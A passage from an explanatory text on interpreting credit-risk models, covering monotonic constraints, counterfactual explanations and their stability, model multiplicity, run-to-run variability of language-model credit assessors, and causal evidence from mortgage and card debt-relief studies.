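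A readable model can also respond in the wrong direction if nobody constrains it. Schwartz and colleagues found that allowing interactions could produce implausible patterns even in a model that adds up one curve per input. On their LendingClub data, this kind of model had an AUC of 0.674, compared with 0.669 for XGBoost. Nine interaction terms improved another accuracy measure by at most 0.4 percent. They conclude that a lender may sometimes leave interactions out.

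### When the constraint is wrong

A reversal can also reflect a real pattern in the data. Lenders often assume that risk rises with the number of loans, but on Poretschkin and Naeven's hand-made scorecard, borrowers with no property loans lose 3 points, those with one or two gain 3, those with three lose 1, and those with four or more lose 8. In the underlying data, the odds of default are about 1.6 times as high with no property loan as with one or two. Poretschkin and Naeven exempted zero loans from the constraint because a lender may know less about people without loans, whose repayment history is short or absent.

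On this card, an applicant loses 6 points by paying off their last mortgage. The scenario moves the applicant into a group that is probably mostly people who never had a mortgage, so the loss is weak evidence of the effect of paying one off. A constraint without the exemption would hide the loss but also make the model underestimate the risk of everyone else in that group.

Suppose the default rate is 8 percent among 1,000 borrowers with no debt and 5 percent among 4,000 borrowers with a small debt. A model whose predicted risk is not allowed to fall as debt rises has to pool the two groups and predict 5.6 percent for both, which is 2.4 points too low for the first group and 0.6 points too high for the second. Koklev recommends leaving inputs like age unconstrained because their effect is often U-shaped. In *Monotonic Constraints*, an example in the documentation of the Python machine-learning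 library scikit-learn, constrained trees follow the general trend of artificial data and ignore both random and non-random variations around it.

A model may predict higher risk for borrowers with no debt than for those with a little. To check whether this pattern is real, the analyst can fit the model with and without a constraint that predicted risk never falls as debt rises, then compare both versions with the outcomes of later loans in the range where they disagree. If later borrowers without debt again default more often than those with a little, and there are enough of them to rule out chance, the analyst should exempt zero debt from the constraint.

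A constraint also applies only to the inputs as the model receives them. Suppose one input is the change in an applicant's debt over six months, and the constraint is that predicted risk never falls as this change increases. If the applicant's debt six months ago had been higher, the change would be smaller, so the predicted risk could be lower even though the constraint holds. Tan notes that many standard measures of trends in borrowing have this property, so a lender that wants the constraint to hold for the original amounts too has to check how it calculates each input from them.

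## How far a scenario describes the model

A frozen model returns the same output every time it scores the same application, so each scenario gives an exact fact about the model. The grid of incomes and debts in the running example gives 25 such facts. Conclusions about applications that nobody has scored, such as an income of 45 with a debt of 25 or an income of 20 with a debt of 100, are less certain because they depend on an assumption about how the model behaves between and beyond the tested points.

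If the model has monotonic constraints on both income and debt, its predicted risk at an income of 45 and a debt of 25 must lie between 0.142 (income 50, debt 20) and 0.366 (income 40, debt 30). Without these constraints, the analyst needs other evidence that the scenarios represent the model's behavior.

### When measures of faithfulness disagree

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does, but researchers measure the match in several ways. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three published measures can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful.

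Two of the measures remove inputs and record how far the model's score for its decision drops. For a refusal, that score is the predicted risk. Sufficiency keeps only the inputs named in the explanation, and a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness removes the named inputs and keeps the rest, and a large drop is good. Both measures were designed for text, where removing an input means deleting words. In a credit application, an analyst would replace the input with an ordinary value.

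Suppose a model starts from a risk of 0.05. It adds 0.30 if the applicant has high debt, a recent late payment or both, and 0.05 if the applicant has a low income. The model gives an applicant with all three a risk of 0.40.

| Explanation | Risk if only this input stays | Drop (sufficiency) | Risk if only this input goes | Drop (comprehensiveness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
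| Low income | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The high debt is the better explanation by sufficiency and the low income by comprehensiveness, and neither result is a mistake. A scenario that changes one input works like the comprehensiveness test. An analyst who lowers only the debt sees no change in the risk and may conclude that the model does not use debt, but lowering the debt and clearing the late payment together cuts the risk to 0.10.

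The third measure, infidelity, applies to importance scores. It uses the scores to predict how the output will change under a range of edits, and averages the squared errors of those predictions. The result depends on which edits are used. For example, the refused applicant's response curve for debt gets steeper as debt rises, so a score that fits a rise of 1 is too low for a rise of 10.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone reporting a faithfulness measure must justify which comparisons it makes, what response counts in the explanation's favour and how it combines the results. They study importance scores and selected inputs, and suggest that the analysis may extend to counterfactual explanations.

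### Applications unlike any in the data

An analyst extrapolates when a scenario lies outside the range of cases the model learned from. This can happen even if each value is ordinary on its own. Many applicants may earn 20 and many may owe 100 without any applicant doing both. Trimming the extremes of each input separately doesn't remove such combinations.

When the training data contain no applicants like the one in a scenario, the prediction depends mostly on the type of model. Suppose a decision tree first separates applicants with debts above 60, and the 300 training applicants in that group all earn more than 70. The group contains no low earners, so the training algorithm cannot learn to treat them differently. If 4 percent of the 300 defaulted and the tree splits the group no further, it predicts a 4 percent default risk for somebody who earns 20 and owes 100.

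The running example extends its formula instead, giving the same person log-odds of −2 − 0.4 + 15 = 12.6, or a risk above 0.99999. The output of a neural network built from units that rise in straight lines will also continue in some direction without limit, while that of a network built from S-shaped units levels off. Each prediction is exactly what its model returns, but no borrower in the data shows which is closest to the truth.

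An analyst can catch the worst cases by counting the real applicants near each grid cell and leaving the cell blank if there are too few. This check is rough, because a cell with many applicants may contain none who resemble the scenario's applicant in age, loan size or payment history.

### Accumulated local effects

The average response curve is computed by scoring every applicant at every grid value, so it includes unrealistic combinations whenever income and debt rise together in the data. Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu proposed an alternative, accumulated local effects, which scores each applicant only at the two ends of the short interval that contains their actual value.

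The analyst divides the range of the input into intervals with edges z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on, usually placed so that each interval holds a similar number of applicants. For interval k, which contains n_k applicants, the average effect is

effect_k = (1/n_k) × sum over the applicants in interval k of [f(z_k, rᵢ) − f(z_{k−1}, rᵢ)]

Adding up the effects gives the curve:

curve(z_k) = effect_1 + effect_2 + … + effect_k − constant

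The constant shifts the curve so that its average over the applicants is zero.

Suppose the lender in the running example has three applicants, and those who earn more also owe more.

| Income | Debt | Interval | Change in risk across the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 10 to 20 | 0.100 |
| 60 | 25 | 20 to 30 | 0.055 |
| 80 | 35 | 30 to 40 | 0.031 |

The accumulated curve rises by 0.186 between a debt of 10 and a debt of 40, while the average response curve rises by 0.225, from 0.072 to 0.297. Almost two thirds of the 0.225 comes from the applicant who earns 40. Calculating the average response curve involves setting this applicant's debt to 40, a full year's income, which nobody in this data owes.

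The accumulated curve also has weaknesses. Its left end describes low earners and its right end high earners, so the total rise of 0.186 applies to no single person. The curve averages within each interval, so opposite effects can still cancel. An interval with few applicants produces a noisy step, which carries the error into every later point. For one applicant's decision, the individual response curve is still the right tool, provided the analyst marks where the data run out.

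### Keeping scenarios plausible

A search for the smallest change can also produce an application unlike any real one, so some methods add a plausibility constraint. *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (Nguyen, Giang and colleagues, 2025) builds on DACE, an earlier method whose objective combines two measures.

The Mahalanobis distance takes correlations between inputs into account. If u and v are the changes in income and debt, each divided by its standard deviation, and ρ is the correlation between income and debt, the distance is

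√[(u² + v² − 2ρuv) / (1 − ρ²)]

If the standard deviations in the running example are 15 for income and 10 for debt, and the two are uncorrelated, raising income to 45 and cutting debt to 17 is a shorter move (0.45) than raising income alone to 48.5 (0.57). With a correlation of 0.6, both moves measure 0.71, and with a higher correlation the combined move is longer. A positive correlation means that higher incomes tend to go with higher debts, so the formula adds more distance to a move that raises income and lowers debt.

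The local outlier factor compares the density of the data around the new application with the density around its nearest neighbours. A value near 1 means that the two densities are similar, and a much larger value means that the application is isolated.

DACE takes a long time to find the exact best counterfactual because it compares every pair of applicants in a reference sample. Nguyen and colleagues rewrote these comparisons so that their number grows with the size of the sample instead of its square. They generated counterfactuals for ten refused applicants per model on the German credit data and on HELOC, with at most four changed inputs and a reference sample of 20. The average outlier factor was between 0.97 and 1.12, and the new version's counterfactuals were as good as the old ones. Nguyen and colleagues report a time saving of at least 50 percent, but their results show 40 to 49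 percent in four of six cases and over 75 percent in the other two. For a random forest on HELOC, the time fell from nearly 19 minutes to 4.

These results show that the answers are typical of the data, but the experiment has no version without the constraint, so it cannot measure how much the constraint contributed. A reference sample of 20 is also small for a data set as large as HELOC.

De Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2026) provide the missing comparison in *P²CE*. Their algorithm searches a grid of possible changes and rejects any candidate that an isolation forest classes as an outlier. An isolation forest splits the data at random until each record stands alone, and records that need few splits are probably unusual. P²CE extends MAPOCAM, which searches without a plausibility check. The researchers also tested DiCE, which uses a genetic algorithm to find counterfactuals that differ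 from one another. The table gives the share of outliers among the counterfactuals for 50 refused applicants, with each method allowed to return several.

| Data and model | DiCE | MAPOCAM | P²CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, boosted trees | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| German credit, neural network | 20% | 14% | 5% |
| Taiwanese credit cards, boosted trees | 83% | 13% | 6% |
| Taiwanese credit cards, neural network | 93% | 11% | 1% |

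The outlier test was set to flag 5 percent of real applicants, so the P²CE answers look about as typical as real applications. The test is a variant of the isolation forest that P²CE uses as its filter, which gives P²CE some advantage. In a simpler trial with logistic regression on the Taiwanese data, the filter reduced outliers from 8 to 6 percent, a difference of one applicant out of 50, and barely increased the size of the average change. The need for a plausibility check therefore depends heavily on the search method and the model. DiCE's outlier rate of 93 percent is a reason not to treat its default output as a description of realistic borrowers.

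A plausible scenario can still be out of reach for a particular applicant. Limiting scenarios to plausible ones also makes them less suitable for stress tests, where an analyst may want to know how the model treats a combination of income and debt that is rare now but could become common in a recession.

### What one counterfactual reveals about its neighbours

Plausibility depends on where a scenario lies, but applicants also need to know whether the model's answer holds for similar scenarios. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000, has $4,000 in her account and is refused a loan. The bank suggests raising her balance to $14,000. She works out that if her income rises to $55,000, she can save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34.

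Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would be enough too, and that the suggestion will still hold when she is two years older and earns more. She might also assume that the bank would give similar applicants the same advice. Günther and colleagues turn these assumptions into definitions. Let f be a score that the lender wants to be high, such as the probability of repayment, and t the score needed for approval. The applicant is x₀ and the counterfactual is x_C.

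Monotonicity means that increasing an input further keeps the approval. For input j,

f(x_C + λe_j) ≥ t for every λ ≥ 0

where e_j is a step of one unit in input j alone.

The counterfactual is stable if each input has a lower bound l and an upper bound u, with x_C strictly between them, such that

f(x) ≥ t for every x between l and u

The bounds form a box of approved applications around the counterfactual. Some bounds may be infinite.

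The counterfactual is stable around the input if there is a box around the original applicant in which everybody is refused and the same change would get everybody approved:

f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (x_C − x₀)) for every x between l and u

In the running example, an income of 48.5 with a debt of 20 lies on the cut-off line. Any box around it contains applications with slightly more debt, which the lender refuses, so this counterfactual is unstable. An income of 52 with a debt of 18 is stable, because the lender accepts everyone with an income above 50 and a debt below 20. Risk falls with income and rises with debt, so the highest risk in the box around this second counterfactual is at an income of 50 and a debt of 20. One extra run there gives a risk of 0.142, which confirms that the counterfactual is stable.

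The same advice, to earn 12 more and owe 2 less, also works for every applicant who earns between 38 and 42 and owes between 18 and 22. The lender refuses all of them now and would accept them all after the change.

For a smooth model, the nearest accepted application always lies on the cut-off line, so a search for the smallest change produces an unstable counterfactual. An analyst who wants a stable one has to use a larger change.

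### The two theorems

Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could be. They start with all continuous functions that agree with the model's score for the applicant, then keep only those that also fit the explanation. To compare the two collections, they draw n random applicants and flip a coin to label each one +1 or −1. In each collection, they find the function that best matches the labels, giving high scores to applicants labeled +1 and low scores to those labeled −1. The average quality of the best match, known as Rademacher complexity, measures how freely the functions in a collection can vary. The explanation is informative if it lowers this average.

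Their first theorem states that a counterfactual is not informative if it is neither stable nor stable around the input. For any random applicants and any function that matched their labels before the counterfactual was given, another continuous function takes the same values at those applicants and also passes through the counterfactual. It needs only a narrow spike there, so the explanation rules out nothing that matters for matching the labels. Monotonicity alone doesn't help, because it only fixes the score along a line, and random applicants almost never fall on that line.

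By the second theorem, a counterfactual with either kind of stability is informative. There is some chance that all the random applicants land in the box of approved applications and draw the label −1. Functions that fit the explanation must then score them at least t, while functions that ignore it can score them close to 0, so fitting the explanation lowers the average match.

The second theorem guarantees that a counterfactual gives some information, however little. With a single random applicant, the average falls by t/2 times the share of applicants in the box, where t is a repayment probability, 0.85 in the running example. A box with 10 percent of applicants lowers the average by 0.0425, and a box with one applicant in 100,000 lowers it by about 0.000004. Both counterfactuals count as informative, but the smaller box would be useless to somebody saving for two years.

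The first theorem is also limited because it assumes that the reader knows only that the model is continuous. Suppose income and debt are the model's only inputs, and the lender guarantees that predicted risk never rises with income and never falls with debt. One accepted application with an income of 48.5 and a debt of 20 then proves that everyone who earns more and owes less would be accepted too. A monotonic constraint on every input can therefore make even an unstable counterfactual informative.

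Neither theorem covers a new model. If the lender retrains while the applicant is saving, the box may move.

### Explanation cards

An explanation card gives the applicant the box along with the counterfactual. Günther and colleagues made one for a decision tree trained on the South German credit data. In their example, the system has refused an applicant for lack of savings, and the card suggests opening a savings account and depositing 100 Deutschmarks (DM).

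According to the card, this remains valid as long as the applicant keeps more than 100 DM in savings and does not open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference. Changes in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may alter the decision. The card also gives the same refusal and advice for similar applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings.

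The card's condition on the checking account is useful because an applicant who saw only the counterfactual would not know that opening an ordinary bank account might undo the benefit of saving. The advice on a second card, for a tree that predicts income, is for a person with a bachelor's degree to get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week. The card includes the condition that their education does not go beyond a master's, so a doctorate could reverse the result.

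For a single tree, the software can read the box from the tests that lead to the counterfactual's leaf. The theorems assume continuous functions, so they do not cover trees, whose predictions jump, but every application in a leaf gets the same prediction by construction. A boosted model has hundreds of trees, and the box on which they all stay constant may be tiny. The lender then has to search for a larger box in which the trees' total stays on the right side of the cut-off.

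Günther and colleagues did not test whether applicants understand the cards better than counterfactuals alone, and leave user studies to later work. They cite earlier research in which people found regions easier to understand than single points.

They also propose a card for SHAP, using a model of heart disease. In one plot, the SHAP values for age rise with age among similar patients, but the predicted risk for one patient falls when only age increases. The two trends can differ because changing age also changes the SHAP values of the other inputs. To guard against this, they add to the card the range of changes in prediction from varying age for each patient in the group, which amounts to running scenarios.

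Importance scores in credit can be unstable too. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) audits a combination of several credit-risk models and finds that similar applicants receive materially different explanations. The model also failed the paper's standard for stability under small input changes, scoring 0.078 when the limit was 0.05. A developer can also deliberately build a model whose explanations mislead.

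### Equally accurate models, different answers

A scenario can describe one model faithfully and still depend on which model the lender happened to choose. Suppose every applicant in the lender's data owes exactly half a year's income. The running example then gives the same predictions for all of them as this simpler model:

log-odds = −0.5 − 0.02 × income

No accuracy test on this data can distinguish the running example's model from the simpler one. Yet cutting the refused applicant's debt to 14.2 reaches the cut-off in the running example and has no effect in the simpler model. With debt held at 20, an income of 48.5 is enough in the running example but leaves a risk of 0.187 in the simpler model. Changing only one input always moves the applicant off the line on which all the data lie, where both models are extrapolating and can disagree. Real incomes and debts are less tightly tied,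 but any correlation between them leaves some room for models that fit the data equally well to disagree about scenarios.

Researchers call a set of models that perform about equally well a Rashomon set. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that such models may behave similarly in one region of inputs and differently in another. In an example with synthetic data from *Performance is not enough* (2023), a linear model, a decision tree, a neural network and a random forest each explain 72.9 percent of the variation in the outcome, but their average response curves differ for two of the three inputs.

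The consequences for an applicant could be large. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of a borrower who needs £5,000 more income under one model and £15,000 more under another that is just as accurate.

Measurements on credit data support the same conclusion, but less directly. One of the four similarly accurate home-loan models from Wells Fargo responded more strongly to the loan-to-value ratio than two others. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), Lin and Wang trained 100 boosted models of default on Taiwanese credit cards, changing only the random seed. The models' AUCs lay between 0.774 and 0.781. Lin and Wang ranked the inputs by total SHAP value in each model and found that the consistency of an input's rank across the models depended on how important the input was.

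Ranks do not show how much the 100 models would differ in their response to a lower card balance. The same design could measure this with little extra work, by changing one customer's balance, scoring the customer with all 100 models and reporting the spread.

There is some evidence that the problem can be less severe in practice than in theory. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, compared similarly accurate models of whether prisoners would reoffend. Models with different coefficients agreed on individuals much more often than worst-case guarantees suggest. But the study compared predictions for real people, and models that agree on those can still disagree on scenarios. For example, the two models above disagree completely about debt even though they agree on every applicant.

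An analyst can run the scenario on several models that perform almost equally well and report the range of results. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) averages the response curves of all models in such a set and uses resampling to put an interval around the average. The interval helps the analyst judge whether a pattern comes from the data or from one model. An applicant who wants to know how to get accepted still needs the result from the lender's model, since the average may not match any of the models.

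### Language models as credit assessors

A single scenario is less conclusive when the assessor is a language model, because the same prompt can produce different answers. The model writes its answer piece by piece and normally picks each piece at random according to calculated probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies.

In October 2026, Garcia-Lorite and Merino tested this on a borrower who earned €60,000 a year, paid €24,000 a year on debts and had missed no payments (*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, 2026). The prompt included the rules for classifying risk by debt-to-income ratio: below 30 percent is low, 30 to 50 percent is medium and above 50 percent is high, with stricter treatment for missed payments. The borrower's ratio is 40 percent, so the correct answer is medium.

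The test used five wordings of the question, each run 100 times at three temperatures on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Some runs wrongly classified the borrower as high risk, and how often this happened depended strongly on the wording. Telling the model to review the ratio didn't solve the problem, and some rewordings made the results worse.

The count also depended on how the researchers read the answers. When the prompt asked for a classification followed by an explanation, some answers began with "high risk" but changed to "medium" further down. When the final classification was counted instead of the first, every answer to that wording was correct.

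The experiment changed the wording, not income or debt, but it shows how a scenario can lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose an analyst raises the yearly debt payments to €31,000, which brings the ratio to 52 percent, so the correct answer is "high". If the model wrongly returned "high" in the single run before the change and returns "high" again after it, the analyst sees no difference and concludes that the model ignores debt.

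An analyst who compares one run before an edit with one run after it can also easily mistake random variation for an effect of the edit. If the model returns "medium" in 90 percent of runs and "high" in 10 percent, two runs on the same application will differ 18 percent of the time.

The remedy is to run the original and the edited application many times each and compare the share of runs that give each answer. Garcia-Lorite and Merino measure the difference with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. If "high" rises from 10 to 20 of 100 runs, the distance is 0.10. Chance alone would typically make two batches of 100 runs on the same application differ by about 0.03, and by 0.10 or more about one time in twenty. Detecting a smaller effect takes more runs.

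The number of runs needed also depends on how varied the answers are. In a second experiment, in which the model named the best music album ever, raising the number of runs from 50 to 300 revealed no new answers to the plain question. When the prompt included a dislike of the usual favourite, the same increase raised the number of different answers from 7 to 11. Rare answers matter in lending because even an occasional wrong refusal affects a real person. The same information also had a different effect when it came in the same prompt as the question than when it came in an earlier one. Every scenario should therefore use the same wording and layout, with only the income or debt figure changed.

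Language models can also explain their own answers, and scenarios offer a way to test the explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models, all older than today's leading ones, to classify people in seven data sets and explain each answer. Other language models then predicted the answer for a similar person who differed in at most two features, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

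(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 percent of the possible improvement. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent, so their explanations contained information about their behaviour. But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that they led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

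None of the data sets concerned lending. The researchers also collected only one answer per person from each model, so some of the apparently misleading explanations may reflect an answer that would have changed on a second run.

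## Why a change in the score is not a change in the borrower's risk

Raising the refused applicant's income from 40 to 50 lowers the predicted risk from 0.214 to 0.142. Even if the lender's model is frozen, the scenario is plausible, and every equally accurate model gives the same result, this is a fact about the model. A raise of 10 would not necessarily make the applicant a third less likely to default, because the people in the lender's data who earned more also differed from the others in ways that a raise doesn't change.

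### Editing a field and changing an income

A causal diagram lists the variables in a situation and draws an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A small one for a borrower looks like this:

- hidden circumstances → income, debt, default
- income → debt, default
- debt → default

Hidden circumstances are things that affect the borrower's finances but don't appear on the application, such as job security, health or relatives who can help with a bill.

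The model calculates predicted risk from the income and debt fields. Editing the income field changes the model's input but not the borrower's actual earnings, debts or job. A real raise changes the borrower's income and whatever that income affects. It may make the instalments easier to pay, and it may also lead the borrower to take on more debt.

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, give the example of a teacher estimating how long each student studied from their grades, which hours of study affect. The estimates may be good, but adding points to a grade does not add hours of study. Income in a credit model can work like the grade if it mostly reveals something else that affects repayment.

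Suppose a lender has 2,000 past borrowers, half with secure jobs and half without. At every income level, 5 percent of the secure group and 20 percent of the insecure group defaulted.

| | Secure job | Insecure job | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 800 people, 40 defaults | 200 people, 40 defaults | 8% |
| Low income | 200 people, 10 defaults | 800 people, 160 defaults | 17% |

A model with income as its only input predicts a default risk of 17 percent for low earners and 8 percent for high earners. Both predictions are accurate, and a scenario that moves a low earner into the high-income group lowers the prediction by 9 points. But income has no effect on default in this population. After a raise, a borrower with an insecure job would still have a 20 percent risk.

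### When an average response curve is a causal effect

If the lender also records job security, the 9-point difference disappears. The model then predicts 5 percent for secure borrowers and 20 percent for insecure ones at either income, so the average response curve is flat at 12.5 percent.

Zhao and Hastie explain why the curve is right in this case. Friedman's formula for the average response curve is the same as one that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993 for calculating causal effects without an experiment, known as back-door adjustment:

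average risk if everyone's income were v = sum over r of [default rate at income v and other inputs r] × [share of applicants with other inputs r]

The average response curve puts the model's prediction in place of the default rate. It therefore equals the causal effect if the predictions are close to the true default rates and the other inputs meet two conditions, which Pearl called the back-door criterion:

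- None of the other inputs is an effect of income, either directly or through another variable.
- The other inputs block every back-door path, meaning any route through the diagram that starts with an arrow pointing into income and ends at default.

A back-door path usually runs through a common cause. In the population above, the path runs from income back to job security and on to default. Recording job security blocks it.

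Credit data usually break both conditions. Applications contain little about health, family support or the chance of losing a job, so back-door paths stay open. Lenders also have repayment records only for the applicants they accepted, which adds a further distortion. Several inputs are also effects of income or debt, including the interest rate, the use of available credit and the number of late payments.

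If heavy debt makes people miss payments, a debt scenario that holds late payments fixed leaves out part of the harm that debt does. Dropping late payments from the model restores that part, but it also removes one of the best signs of hidden trouble, so the model attributes to debt the effects of whatever caused that trouble.

Adding inputs can even create a noncausal link between income and default. Suppose family wealth affects income and the credit score, while health affects the credit score and default. Among people with the same score, those from poorer families will tend to be healthier, because better health offsets the effect of lower wealth on the score. Comparing applicants with equal scores therefore links income to default through health, even though income and health are unrelated among applicants as a whole. Zhao and Hastie show a diagram with this structure, in which adjusting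 for such an input alone is not enough to identify the causal effect.

When income affects some of the model's other inputs, the analyst has to choose which effect of income to measure. The total effect of a raise includes the changes it causes in the other inputs, while the direct effect holds those inputs fixed. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that an ordinary average response curve shows a form of direct effect, with every other input kept at the value it had before the change. The paper also defines a total dependence plot, in which a causal model recalculates the other inputs before the black-box model scores the case.

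The two effects can point in opposite directions. In Zhao and Hastie's Boston housing data, prices were higher in districts farther from the main employment centres. But in a random forest's individual response curves, predicted prices fell as distance rose and the district's other attributes stayed the same. The fall was substantial only very close to the city. Zhao and Hastie think the higher prices farther out are probably an indirect effect of distance, for example through lower crime.

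In the running example, suppose the refused applicant borrows 0.5 more for every extra unit of income. Raising income from 40 to 50 lowers the predicted risk by 7.2 points if debt stays at 20, but by only 3.2 points, to 0.182, if debt rises to 25.

Past decisions can also affect the data a model learns from. Zhao and Hastie describe a model of death from pneumonia that learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The hospitals had a policy of sending those patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved lives. Anyone who read the model causally would have concluded that asthma protects patients from dying of pneumonia.

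Zhao and Hastie conclude that a causal reading needs an accurate model, knowledge of the causal structure and suitable plots. Even then, they would use the plots to suggest causal hypotheses, and would test those hypotheses with a randomised trial or a carefully designed observational study. Researchers have run several such studies on debt.

### What happened when lenders cut mortgage debt

Ganong and Noel (2018), in *Liquidity vs. Wealth in Household Debt Obligations*, studied American homeowners who had fallen behind on their mortgages after the 2008 financial crisis. Many owed more than their house was worth. A government programme called HAMP lowered their monthly payments to 31 percent of income, and some of them also had part of their debt forgiven. Payments were the same with or without forgiveness for the first five years, so comparing the two groups isolates the effect of owing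 less.

Loan servicers, the companies that collect mortgage payments, used a Treasury formula to help decide which borrowers received forgiveness. The formula estimated whether forgiveness would leave the lender better off. The share of borrowers who received it jumped by 41 percentage points where the lender's estimated gain crossed zero. Borrowers just above and just below that line were otherwise alike, so comparing their default rates, a method called regression discontinuity, would show the effect of forgiveness.

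At the cutoff, loan forgiveness rose by an average of $30,000, which reduced the loan by an amount equal to 11 percent of the house's value. The default rate, meaning the share of borrowers who fell 90 days behind within about three years, changed by less than one percentage point. The data rule out a fall of more than five percentage points.

The Treasury had its own model of default, based on historical data, which servicers used in the formula. Ganong and Noel ran that model for borrowers at the cutoff, and it predicted that forgiveness would lower the default rate by 6.6 percentage points. The prediction was wrong about what happened when real borrowers owed less. This comes close to a direct test of whether a scenario can be read as a forecast.

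Ganong and Noel suggest that the historical pattern was misleading because borrowers with little equity had often bought near the height of the boom and may have been less creditworthy in other ways. The fall in house prices that left them underwater may also have coincided with other local economic shocks. In the causal diagram, both explanations correspond to open back-door paths between debt and default.

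Borrowers whose monthly payments were already below 31 percent of income did not qualify for HAMP, but the bank's own programme cut payments by more than HAMP did, mainly by spreading the loan over more years. Payments fell by 18 percentage points more just below the 31 percent line than just above it, while the present value of the debt stayed about the same. The default rate over the next two years was 31.6 percent just above the line and 6.0 percentage points lower just below it.

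The same data contain a pattern like the one in the pneumonia model. Above the line, borrowers whose payments had taken a larger share of income defaulted less, because the rules gave them larger cuts. A model trained on these loans without data on the size of the cut could learn to predict lower risk for borrowers with heavier payment burdens.

The journal version, Ganong and Noel (2020), *Liquidity versus Wealth in Household Debt Obligations*, keeps both findings. They apply to borrowers who still owed more than the house was worth after the forgiveness, usually about 115 percent of its value. These borrowers could not pay off the loan by selling the house, or borrow against the house, so owing less gave them no cash. Forgiveness that reduced the debt below the house's value might have a different effect.

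### What happened when lenders cut card debt

*Targeted Debt Relief and the Origins of Financial Distress* (Dobbie and Song, 2019) reports what looks like the opposite result for credit cards. The experiment ran from January 2005 to August 2006 at Money Management International, the largest non-profit credit counselling agency in the United States, and covered 78,438 people who had asked for help with card debt. The control group received the usual offer, a plan to repay all their card debt over three to five years. The treatment group was offered a plan with monthly payments up to $92 lower and up to $4,302 more of interest and fees written off at the end.

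Being offered the generous plan made people more likely to finish repaying and less likely to file for bankruptcy. Eleven card issuers had offered different mixes of the two kinds of relief, so Dobbie and Song separated their effects by comparing people who held the same set of cards but owed different proportions of their debt on each.

For borrowers with the most debt, the largest write-off raised the chance of finishing the plan by 4.4 percentage points and cut the chance of bankruptcy by a third, or 3.5 points. It also raised employment by 4.2 points. The largest cut in monthly payments had no significant effect on finishing the plan and appeared to raise bankruptcy by 2.3 points. Dobbie and Song (2020) reach the same conclusion in the journal version.

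Lower payments prevented defaults on mortgages but smaller debts did not, while the opposite was true for credit cards. Several differences help to explain this.

Lower card payments made the plan four months longer on average. Dobbie and Song calculate that the extra time for a job loss or other shock to occur cancelled almost all the benefit of having more cash. The extra years on a mortgage come at the end, long after the two years in which Ganong and Noel counted defaults.

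The type of debt also matters. Defaulting on a mortgage can cost people their home, so Ganong and Noel suspect that borrowers weigh the total owed less emotionally when the debt is on a card. Dobbie and Song warn against applying their own results to mortgages, because a lack of cash may matter more to homeowners, who have fewer options.

The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. Ganong and Noel scaled the card result, from an earlier draft, to the size of their own treatment and found that it fell within their margin of error. The card experiment also provides stronger evidence about the generous plan as a whole than about the separate effects of write-offs and lower payments, because the agency assigned the plan at random but the mix of the two depended on where people had chosen to borrow.

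Response curves and counterfactual explanations don't distinguish between the ways a borrower's debt can change. In the running example, cutting debt from 20 to 14.2 lowers the predicted risk to 0.15 whether the borrower paid the difference from savings, the lender forgave it or a relative took it over. The model takes debt as a single number, but the effect on the borrower depends on how the debt changed.

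### Newer evidence on cash, income and scores

A larger experiment suggests that cash is often the link. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Mexican bank randomly assigned 144,000 cardholders to annual interest rates of 15, 25, 35 or 45 percent and minimum payments of 5 or 10 percent of the balance. Over the 26 months of the experiment, 19 percent of borrowers defaulted.

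Cutting the interest rate from 45 to 15 percent lowered default by 2.5 percentage points and had no effect on the newest customers. Staff at Mexico's central bank had predicted an average fall of 8.6 points. Doubling the minimum payment raised default by 0.8 points during the experiment and lowered it by 1 point afterwards, perhaps because people had paid off more of their debt by then.

Castellanos and colleagues also matched the cardholders to their employment records. They used mass layoffs to identify people who had lost a job through no fault of their own. Job loss raised default by 7.6 percentage points over the next 18 months, about seven times the effect of the interest cut over the same period.

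Per peso lost, though, the three changes had similar effects. Each 1,000 pesos of cash lost over 18 months was associated with a rise in default of 0.36 to 0.51 points, whether the cause was job loss, a higher interest rate or a higher minimum payment. Job loss raised default more overall because people lost more cash.

This is fairly strong evidence that income affects default, but it doesn't justify using a credit model to estimate the size of the effect. Income can fall because a borrower loses a job, which also brings other changes. More than four fifths of Mexican workers who lose a formal job are working informally in the next quarter, so a scenario that sets income to zero would describe few of them.

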